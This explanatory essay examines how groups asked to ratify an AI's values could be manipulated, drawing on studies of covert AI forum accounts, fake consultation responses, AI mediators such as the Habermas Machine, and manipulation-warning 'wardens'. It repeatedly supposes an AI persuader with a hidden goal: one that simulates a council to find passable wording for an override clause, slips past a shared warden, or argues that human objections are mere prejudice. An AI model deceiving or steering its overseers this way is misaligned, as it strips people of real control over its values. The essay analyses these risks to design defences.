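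Fake support can also backfire. In Coweta, Oklahoma, council members received nearly 300 near-identical messages in favour of a data centre. The vice mayor contacted one supposed sender, who opposed the project and hadn't written to anyone. Blaze Media's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse*, an opinion column hostile to the project, says the developer dropped the plan after strong local opposition and scrutiny of the messages. A persuader that expected to be found out might even fake support for a proposal it wanted to defeat.

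None of these cases includes proof that AI wrote the comments. The better evidence on undisclosed AI participants comes from experiments.

### AI accounts on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. Willison (2025) says in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts.

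According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The researchers' draft put the AI's success rate at three to six times that of human users. This comparison is less reliable than the experiments with debaters and canvassers because ordinary forum users may put little effort into a comment. The draft also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061.

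The experiment's accounts made their arguments under false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Anyone who changed their mind because of the counsellor's professional experience was relying on experience that didn't exist.

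The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed their use of AI. The moderators replied that the team had manipulated people without their consent, and filed a complaint. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but refused to block publication, though the team later dropped the study.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the draft's claim that users "never raised concerns" about AI comments. This shows that AI accounts could take part in a well-moderated forum for months without being exposed. The experiment couldn't test whether they could control a group's verdict, because the forum makes no collective decisions and a delta records only one person's reaction.

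### Can people recognise an AI teammate?

People on a forum may suspect AI without saying so, so their silence is weak evidence that they can't recognise it. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, asked people directly. They put 786 participants into three-member teams that worked by text chat on a survival problem, a piece of creative writing or an ethical dilemma. Some teams included one or two undisclosed AI agents, which were told to be either supportive or contrarian.

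Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. They did no better on the ethical dilemmas than on the other tasks, and those who knew more about AI had no clear advantage. Many relied on how fast or fluently a teammate wrote, which was a poor guide.

Software could very accurately tell the AI agents from the humans using patterns in the conversations, so an organiser could screen a discussion in ways its members can't. But these agents weren't trying to evade the software, and a persuader who knew about the screening would presumably adapt. Participants weren't told beforehand to watch for AI. A warning might have helped them, or just made them suspect more humans of being AI.

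The supportive agents earned more trust than the contrarian ones (5.6 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale). A planted participant might therefore be more effective if it agreed with people for most of a meeting and tried to sway them only on the clause that mattered.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), by Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, considers what might happen if many such agents worked together. The paper defines an *AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities, pursue a common goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to detect because they repeated the same text. A swarm could give each persona its own history and opinions, and let them disagree about minor points while slowly creating the appearance of agreement on the main one. The paper's warning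 is based on existing capabilities, and it doesn't report an experiment in which a swarm changed a public decision.

### How many planted members does it take?

A small group may be able to change what everyone else does if its members never give way. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, people were paired up and shown a photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name, and over many rounds each group settled on one name.

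The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name. When these people made up less than about 25% of the group, the group kept the old name. At around 25% or more, the group switched to the new one, and one additional person could be enough to cause the switch.

That figure probably doesn't carry over to an AI's values. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money only by matching, so switching made sense once enough partners used the new name. An approver who objects to an override clause would give up something she cares about by switching. She might also vote only once, in secret, with no reward for agreeing with others. The result is more relevant to the social side of a meeting, where members want to get along and may adopt assumptions the others seem to share.

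Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a similar game among language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Committed minorities could overturn conventions there too, but the size they needed varied between models. The threshold in one kind of group therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold in another.

Planted members can change the result of a vote even if they influence nobody. Suppose three of a council's twelve members work for the persuader. Under simple majority rule, which requires seven votes, the persuader needs only four of the nine honest members to approve a draft. If eight votes are required, the persuader needs five of them. Under unanimity, the persuader still needs all nine, but a single planted member can block any draft.

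### Which procedures are most exposed?

A persuader may need only an email address for each participant it adds to an open online consultation, whereas to gain seats on a council it has to get people appointed.

| Procedure | Adding fake participants | Misleading real participants about what others think |
|---|---|---|
| Open online consultation | Easy unless organisers check identities | Easy if participants can see comments or running totals |
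| Invited online sample | Harder, but fakes may join the pool it comes from | Hard if people answer separately |
| Assembly chosen by lottery | Hard if names come from a population register | Possible through the news and private messages |
| Mass vote | Hard if there is a reliable electoral register | Easy during a public campaign |

Inviting people through a survey company, as Huang and colleagues did for Collective Constitutional AI, keeps out accounts that just follow a link, but only if the company knows who its respondents are. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those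 polls were close, so reversing a clear result would take many more.

A lottery is better protected, but less so when few of the people invited accept. A persuader who controls 1,000 people in a city of a million can expect only 0.1 of 100 seats if everyone invited accepts. If all the persuader's people accept but only 3% of others do, the expected number rises to about three. Three people are too few to control a vote of 100, but the persuader could still have a planted member in several of the small discussion groups.

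The size of a mass vote gives some protection against fake participants. If 46% of a city's 400,000 voters approve a draft, a persuader would need more than 32,000 fake votes to give it a majority. Misleading real voters about how popular the draft is would probably be easier.

Polis, the platform that Huang and colleagues used, can also host consultations open to anyone with a link. A rule requiring agreement across opinion groups changes how a persuader could use fake accounts. Suppose 1,000 real participants form two equal opinion groups, and a principle needs a score of 0.723 to pass, as in 2023. The table shows how many fake accounts a persuader would need if it could place them in either group.

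| Goal | Simple majority | Cross-group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a principle with 40% support in each group | 201 | About 3,000 |
| Block a principle with 90% support in each group | 800 | 61 |

The cross-group rule makes an unpopular principle about 15 times as hard to pass, but it also makes a popular one about 13 times as easy to block. In reality, so many fake accounts would also change how the software sorted people into groups. If the fake accounts formed their own group, they could block almost anything, because the groups' scores are multiplied together and one low score pulls down the result. They still couldn't pass the unpopular principle, because the two real groups would reject it.

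The rule does not necessarily prevent wrongful approval, because a persuader could get much of what it wanted just by keeping a popular principle out of the document. That principle might be, for example, that an AI must never override people's stated wishes. Organisers could reduce this risk by investigating any principle that loses support suddenly or in only one group, but genuine minorities also vote together, and the rule exists to protect them.

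### What would keep fake participants out?

Checking identities is the obvious defence, and the Southern California agency has considered a secure portal for comments. When it checked 172 messages after receiving them, senders confirmed only two. A rule that discarded all the others would probably have excluded some genuine messages.

Identity checks before people take part should work better, but they exclude those without the right documents and may deter people who fear being identified. An employee of an AI company might not want to criticise its draft under her own name. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted body would check that she is a real person and give her one credential, which she could use online without revealing who she is. This would limit how many accounts one operator could create, but it wouldn't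 stop real people from selling their access or letting an AI system write everything they submit.

Meeting in person makes it much harder for an AI to pose as a member, at least for now. But a human working for the persuader can still attend, and a genuine member can read out what an AI told her beforehand. Meeting in person is also expensive and excludes people who can't travel or take time off.

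A secret ballot also helps, because members can't see a false majority forming and a persuader who buys votes can't easily check how the sellers voted. But secrecy also protects planted members' votes. If organisers discover a planted member after the vote, they can't remove that person's ballot and may have to rerun the vote.

Random invitation is probably the best protection against a flood of fake votes, because a persuader can't increase its chances of being invited by creating more accounts. It also keeps out volunteers, who may include the only person to have read the whole document and noticed an override clause. Organisers can avoid this loss by handling arguments and votes separately. Anyone could submit an objection, under any name, and the approvers would judge it by its content, as Herz recommends for regulators. Only people the organisers had selected and checked could vote.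 Coordinated or fake participants could still bury the good objections under thousands of plausible bad ones, so somebody would have to sort them, and the approvers would need a way to check what that person had left out.

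## What changes when an AI drafts, summarises or moderates for the group?

An AI system could sort thousands of objections in minutes, so organisers will be tempted to use one. They may also let it write the summary, answer members' questions and chair the small groups. This would save a lot of work, but every member would then depend on the same system's wording.

Suppose 5,000 people comment on a draft, and an AI sorts their comments under 20 headings for a council of twelve. If the AI files forty objections to the override clause under "user autonomy" with 600 complaints about content filters, all twelve members will probably miss the objections. A persuader who controls the AI, or an AI that is itself the persuader, needs the council to accept only one misleading summary. A summary can also hide objections by accident, because every summary leaves something out.

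### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find a statement they can all support. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of five.

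Members never spoke to each other. The AI acted like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a settlement:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a vote-counting rule combines the predictions to choose which ones to show.
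4. Members rank the statements they see, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

Each question took about 15 minutes. Members preferred the revision about two-thirds of the time.

In 75 groups, the researchers also had one participant act as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators weren't professionals. The AI's statements were slightly longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

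### Finding common ground or moving people towards it

An AI mediator can find a position that people already accept, or can change what they accept. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Mediation raised the average score by about eight points. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in 75 other groups whose members just read and rated each other's opinions.

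When members disagreed at the start, people changed their minds towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The AI's statements still reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revisions.

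The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, though without expert witnesses. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Members may have found each other's reasons convincing, or the AI's wording may have influenced them.

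Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved further towards a position when the AI's statements leaned that way. They found no clear link, which is good evidence against a crude political slant. But the test measured only where each statement fell between "agree" and "disagree", so it could miss a statement that fell in the middle but left out the most important objection. Opinions also converged when members preferred the human mediator's statement. Mediation itself may therefore change people's opinions, which would give any mediator some power over the result.

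Agreeing with a group statement is also weaker than ratifying it. The researchers point out that people may endorse a statement because it seems a fair outcome of the discussion, even if they don't agree with all of it.

A persuader could use the same machinery to find wording that the group would approve. Suppose an AI wants to keep the override clause, and each wording it tries has a 10% chance of getting past the council. If it writes 32 versions, and their chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one would pass. An accurate model of the members' preferences could then identify that version. A limit on resubmission wouldn't help, because the AI would test the versions in simulation and show the council only the one it selected.

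### Larger groups and reluctant participants

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss how each part of the system could treat people unfairly. The model that drafts statements might never write the one a minority wants, and the model that makes predictions about members might misjudge people who don't write in standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions about them, and letting human mediators edit the AI's drafts.

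These checks become harder as groups grow. Nobody can easily tell whether one page fairly represents 1,000 opinions, or whether the AI invented some of them. The paper's proposed solution is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Members could at least check the statement from their own table. But an unusual objection could be left out in any of the three rounds of summarising. If it had a 70% chance of being included each time, it would reach the final statement only 34% of the time. Organisers should therefore publish every table's statement, so that people can look for objections that were left out later.

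*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that maximises agreement may conflict with the free communication he had in mind. When a group is asked to ratify an AI's values, such a system might treat a justified refusal as a failure to find the right wording.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-facilitated assembly on an AI's values could therefore lose many of the people most likely to object. *Habermolt* (2026) explores a more radical approach, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because human attention limits how much anyone can read and write. If all the representatives ran on the same model, though,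 they could all make the same mistake.

### A facilitator that shifted donations

The Habermas Machine works with written opinions, but an AI can also join a live discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues tested this with 879 people in groups of three (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026). The groups helped divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

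In the first experiment, 68 groups tried three AI models as facilitators. In the second, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as members agreeing too quickly. Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely after talking among themselves.

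The AI facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the AI that stepped in and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. The AIs' instructions covered how to run a discussion, not which charities to favour. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that the AI had made members' proposals, including unusual ones, seem more reasonable by repeating them. They hadn't planned this analysis and looked at many charities, so the result should be replicated.

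With an AI facilitator, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, although participants preferred having one and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The AI also did much of the talking. In the second experiment, the summarising AI wrote about 186 words per round, compared with 128 from all three members together. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 539 words, compared with the members' 116.

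A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to detect steering. A shift of five points would change the verdict on a draft only if the vote was close, but this one seems to have been accidental. The experiment didn't test how far an AI could move a group if it tried.

### Preparing members before they meet

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI that talked with people before a group discussion, not during it. The 1,173 American participants first read about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked with an AI that asked about their reasons, what they didn't know, and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three.

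The groups that had talked with the AI scored higher on a standard measure of discussion quality, which includes giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the median for groups that had watched the video. Only groups whose members disagreed benefited, so this preparation might do little for a council that a persuader had already won over.

Gemma 4 both prepared the participants and scored the quality of their discussions. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had humans check 108 messages, but Gemma 4 might still have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged.

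The AI also changed when people moved, though not how far:

| Before the discussion | Changed their rating before the discussion | Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | Total change by the end (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |
| Answered questions alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Watched an unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |

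Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the AI didn't steer people. That seems fair for an AI instructed to stay neutral. But an AI trying to persuade people could use the same seven minutes to ask leading questions, and a secret vote at the start of the meeting would come too late to reveal the effect. The first vote should therefore happen before members talk with any AI.

### An AI that disagrees with the majority

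AI might also help a group resist pressure by playing devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the majority favours. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, with 48 people in South Korea. Groups of four made business decisions such as whom to promote. Three members played seniors, whose instructions favoured a safe choice, and the fourth played a junior, whose instructions favoured a bold one. The junior's pay supposedly depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

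The AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. Juniors felt only slightly safer disagreeing, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, reported results from 96 people and added another system, which let the junior member send objections privately to an AI that reworded them and posted them as its own. The system was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it (an average of 3.17 out of 7) than without any AI (4.25). Some had watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

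(The average and spread of the juniors' safety scores with the devil's advocate are identical in the two papers. The second experiment therefore probably includes the first one's participants, and the results don't confirm each other independently.)

In both papers' experiments with real people, the AI mainly affected how participants felt and left final decisions largely unchanged. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. This may not be a failure, since the tasks had no agreed right answer and the seniors may have chosen well. But in Asch's experiments a single human ally made people much less likely to conform, and an AI ally may not have the same effect when everyone knows it is an AI.

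### Warning people while they are being persuaded

There is better evidence that *wardens* can change decisions. A warden is a second AI that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and privately warns the person about possible manipulation, but can't block the adviser's messages. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people who chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided how much access to give a coding assistant. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling an investment with a high fee.

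The manipulative adviser got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Giving the adviser information about each person's personality and knowledge didn't significantly help it.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. If these effects carried over to 20 bad drafts and 80 good ones, a warden would prevent seven wrongful approvals and add about seven wrongful rejections. It would then be worth using only if wrongful approvals did more harm than wrongful rejections.

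The warden might help less when a group is approving an AI's values. It cut the adviser's success by 38 to 45 points in three of the tasks, but by only 19 points in the hiring task, and that smaller drop could have been chance. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Approving a statement of values also involves many trade-offs, so it may be more like hiring than like giving a program access to files.

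Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the people receiving advice. Wardens reduced the adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much less capable than the adviser helped. These simulations are useful for comparing wardens, but they don't show how well a weak warden would protect people, because they covered more situations than the human experiment and the adviser's success rate without a warden was much lower.

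A warden could make a big difference to a group vote. If eleven members each had an independent 65.4% chance of falling for a bad draft, a majority would approve it about 86% of the time. If a warden lowered each member's chance to 30.4%, a majority would approve it about 8% of the time.

### If the same model does every job

That 8% assumes that the members' wardens fail independently. Suppose instead that everyone uses the same warden, and that there is a 20% chance the persuader finds an approach the warden can't detect, which leaves each member as easy to fool as without a warden. If each member's overall risk stays at 30.4%, a majority approves the bad draft about 19% of the time instead of 8%.

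The same problem arises if one model drafts the values, summarises them and advises the members. A model that treats the override clause as minor when drafting may leave it out of the summary, then tell a member that the summary covers everything important. If a summariser, an adviser and a critic each had an independent 30% chance of overlooking the clause, all three would overlook it 2.7% of the time. If they were copies of the same model, all three could overlook it close to 30% of the time.

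Using different models from the same developer might not help much, because they may share training methods and the developer may want the draft to pass. In Wachowiak and colleagues' human experiment, the adviser and the warden were both Gemini models, and the warden still worked. But the researchers gave the adviser its hidden goal through instructions that the warden did not receive. If training had given both models the same goal, the warden might have given no warning.

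It would be safer to use models from different developers for drafting, summarising and advising, and to let the approvers choose the models that summarise and advise. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges more than it helped panels of identical models, which gives this some support. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, because they learn from much of the same text, so at least one person should read the whole draft without an AI's help.

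Published transcripts would let outsiders check whether an adviser had made false claims or given members contradictory assurances. Transcripts would help less against the kind of steering found by Parisi and colleagues, who noticed the shift only by comparing many discussions with and without a facilitator. Repeating a member's suggestion looks harmless in any one conversation. Organisers would need to run some groups without AI for that comparison. Publication could also make members less willing to admit doubts, and removing their names may not be enough, because an AI's replies often reveal what someone has said.

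If human critics wrote the case against the draft, members would have something to read that the AI hadn't worded. They should receive it in full, because an AI summary could weaken it. A human author might also be harder to dismiss than the devil's advocate that the seniors ignored. But people write much more slowly than an AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed. Both sides should therefore have the same page limit, including for replies, so that an AI can't answer a two-page objection with thirty pages.

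## Does resisting persuasion also shut out good arguments?

Many protections against manipulation also hinder good arguments, so a council that nobody can manipulate may also be unable to learn from anyone. A page limit that stops an AI from burying an objection in a long answer also stops it from giving a correct answer that takes thirty pages. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the AI that warned people about manipulation also made honest advisers less persuasive.

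Suppose a council opposes a draft nine to three, spends a week discussing it with the AI that wrote it, and then supports it nine to three. The members may have been convinced by a good argument or a bad one, and asking them wouldn't show which. An outsider could check whether the AI's claims were true, whether the same method could have produced the opposite verdict, and whether the members keep their new view after hearing the other side.

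### Manipulated or better informed?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, provide evidence on all three checks. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so people who came to doubt their theory had usually moved closer to the truth. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief from 0 to 100:

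| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Telling the AI to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds but hardly changed its power to argue against them. This protection was therefore selective, which a page limit probably wouldn't be. The instruction worked partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead.

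Checking claims still has limits. The accurate AI raised belief in mostly false theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Similarly, a summary of an AI's values could pass a fact-check if it described 29 pages accurately but omitted the override clause on page 19. When the version without safeguards argued against the theories, people generally ended up closer to the truth, even though 12% of its claims were false.

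Researchers can test whether a method could have produced the opposite verdict by keeping the subject the same and reversing the persuader's aim. When GPT-4o wasn't told to be accurate, it moved people about equally far in either direction, so their new beliefs were poor evidence of whether the theories were true. But the method failed this test even when the AI was arguing for the truth. A good teacher could presumably fool her pupils too, and that doesn't make what she taught them wrong.

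An AI can also pass the test for a bad reason. In the fourth experiment, when researchers told GPT-5.2 to raise belief in the theories, it mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2's resistance favoured the truth, but a model trained to favour an override clause might resist instructions to argue against it just as strongly. Organisers should therefore also give a similar council a version of the draft with a planted flaw and see whether the verdict changes.

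Hearing the other side worked well in these experiments. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19 points on average, to about six points below where it had started. In the fourth, they undid the effect of arguing for a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against it, as a good check should.

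Relying on a critic can fail if the critic is wrong or misses the problem. A council that had learned something true might be argued out of it, as many of Rahman and colleagues' participants were. If the critic missed the problem on page nineteen, a misled council would keep its view. Telling people that an AI has deceived them may also make them overreact, which would be harmful if the draft was good.

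General distrust is also indiscriminate. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. A council of AI sceptics might therefore approve fewer bad drafts, but it would also be harder to convince when the AI was right.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

Researchers know that belief in a false theory should fall, but they rarely know which way people's views on questions of value should move. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore proposes comparing an AI's influence with the effects of deliberative polls instead of with a correct answer. It is somewhat reassuring if people who talk with an AI change their views in roughly the same way as poll participants, but if they move in the opposite direction, someone should find out why.

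*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concern chatbots, including whether they should offer friendship but not romance. The researchers assigned about three-quarters of 4,088 American participants to discuss one group of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to chat with a model about travel. They did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

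After conversations of about ten minutes, 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both on US politics and on chatbots, and the travel group showed no such pattern. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

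The six models influenced people in very similar ways. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this encouraging because no model stood out as unusually biased. It is less encouraging for a council that consults models from different developers hoping they will make different mistakes.

The benchmark assumes that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly for good reasons, such as new information and reflection, and there is some evidence for this. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that gains in knowledge drove opinion change in the Australian poll on becoming a republic. *Beyond Polarization* linked opinion change to well-reasoned arguments but found no similar effect for arguments that were merely new.

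Other evidence raises the possibility that deliberation favours certain views. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, found that poll participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. Their sample was small and left out questions on which opinion hadn't changed, so the tendency may be weaker than it looks. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports that participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change than a control group. Participants may have moved because the facts support those views, or because the people who write briefings favour them.

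The main result of *DeliberationBench* could also reflect a bias shared by language models and the experts who prepare briefings. Both learn from much of the same published material, so their agreement could mean that both lead people into the same mistake. Another weakness is that the chatbot questions come from the poll that Meta helped to organise.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that no choice of briefing material is completely neutral and that an AI might sometimes influence people better than a poll does. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning, but they don't treat a high one as proof of good influence.

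The models in the experiment also had nothing at stake. A system could discuss voting reform fairly and then steer people when its own draft was up for approval. No earlier poll will cover a newly written draft, so organisers would have to run a new poll, without AI, as a baseline.

### Can a philosophical argument be an attack?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed protecting deliberation, the way people decide what they value, from competition for money and power. He counts both thinking alone and discussion as deliberation, and things like business, political campaigns and war as competition. Competition rewards ideas that spread or win, and people might not accept those ideas if they had time to think.

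He would separate the two with the help of AI. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. A truce would be hard to arrange, so each lets a trustworthy AI compete on their behalf and keep them safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take as long as they need to work out what they want, then tell the AIs how to use whatever influence the AIs have gained. This way, a group could consider an AI's values for years without falling behind its competitors.

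Christiano finds persuasion the hardest part to fit in. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, but every conversation gives each a chance to manipulate the other. They could think separately for a long time or agree on rules against manipulation, but he says he has no clean answer. He also worries about what would happen without competition, which tends to weed out groups that reason badly.

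Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, pressed Christiano on manipulation. In his example, an attacker tells an AI to keep talking with Christiano until he adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. Every message could look like ordinary conversation about ethics. The argument might contain a mistake that neither Christiano nor the AI protecting him could detect, because nobody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

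Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as composing one. Suppose each natural remark shifts his opinion by a random amount, averaging zero with a standard deviation of one point. An attacker who thinks of ten remarks each time and sends the most persuasive would shift it by about 1.5 points per remark, or 31 points after twenty. Twenty remarks that nobody had selected would rarely shift it by more than nine. A protector as capable as the attacker should therefore notice that the shifts keep going in the same direction.

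But if there are good reasons to adopt the view, honest remarks might also move him by 1.5 points each. Christiano accepted that a protector might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because it sees only the remarks the attacker sent. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but he and his AI don't. A council judging an AI's draft is often in that position, because the AI may know much about the draft that the members and their advisers don't.

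Dai also saw a danger in filtering messages too strictly. If a protective AI flagged every change of mind it hadn't predicted, people who honestly reached a surprising conclusion would look manipulated. Their own AIs might advise them to keep quiet so that others wouldn't block them. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the filters could predict. Christiano preferred to judge messages by their likely effects instead of working out whether the sender was compromised, but this still requires some idea of which effects are good.

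Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how much is at risk. Christiano guessed that the world might lose 10% of its potential value to fairly avoidable failures of deliberation and another 10% to harder ones. Dai thought the total loss could easily exceed 50%. Neither estimate is based on data, but Dai's helps explain why he wants far more research on what counts as manipulation.

### The cost of fixing today's values

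In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) worries more about people who refuse to change. The author wants thoroughly tested AIs to make most high-stakes decisions and to keep revising their values through moral reflection. Earlier societies all made serious moral mistakes, and ours probably does too, so fixing our values permanently would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs for everyone who came after them.

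According to the essay, human approval would tend to block the most important corrections. People accept the moral changes they mind least, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they least want to give up. If an AI told people to take the suffering of wild animals much more seriously, most would probably ignore it. So even a council that is very hard to manipulate could reject good values.

But an AI with bad values could make the same argument. It could say that the council's objections came from the prejudices of its time, and the council would have no easy way to tell whether this was true. Bentham's Bulldog would require strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and a record of good decisions when less is at stake. The essay also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But Dai's attacker would target that judgement, because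 philosophers might rate a system highly if it is very good at persuading them.

Approvers could let the successor propose changes to its values that take effect only after a new ratification, rather than fix every value or let the AI revise them freely. This would leave room for good arguments, as long as the rules limited the resubmission of rejected changes. The essay recommends that any early transfer of power include a legal way for humans to take it back.

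### The case for a single principal

If an AI can produce good arguments, one well-qualified person might recognise them better than a large group would. Suppose an expert judges drafts correctly 90% of the time, and eleven ordinary members each independently do so 60% of the time. The majority would be right about 75% of the time, and the group would need roughly 40 such members to match the expert.

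Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The same objection applies to a group of beginners. But no record shows how good a successor's values are in the way that results show how good a chess player is. A draft may also involve ethics, law and engineering, and few people are experts in all three.

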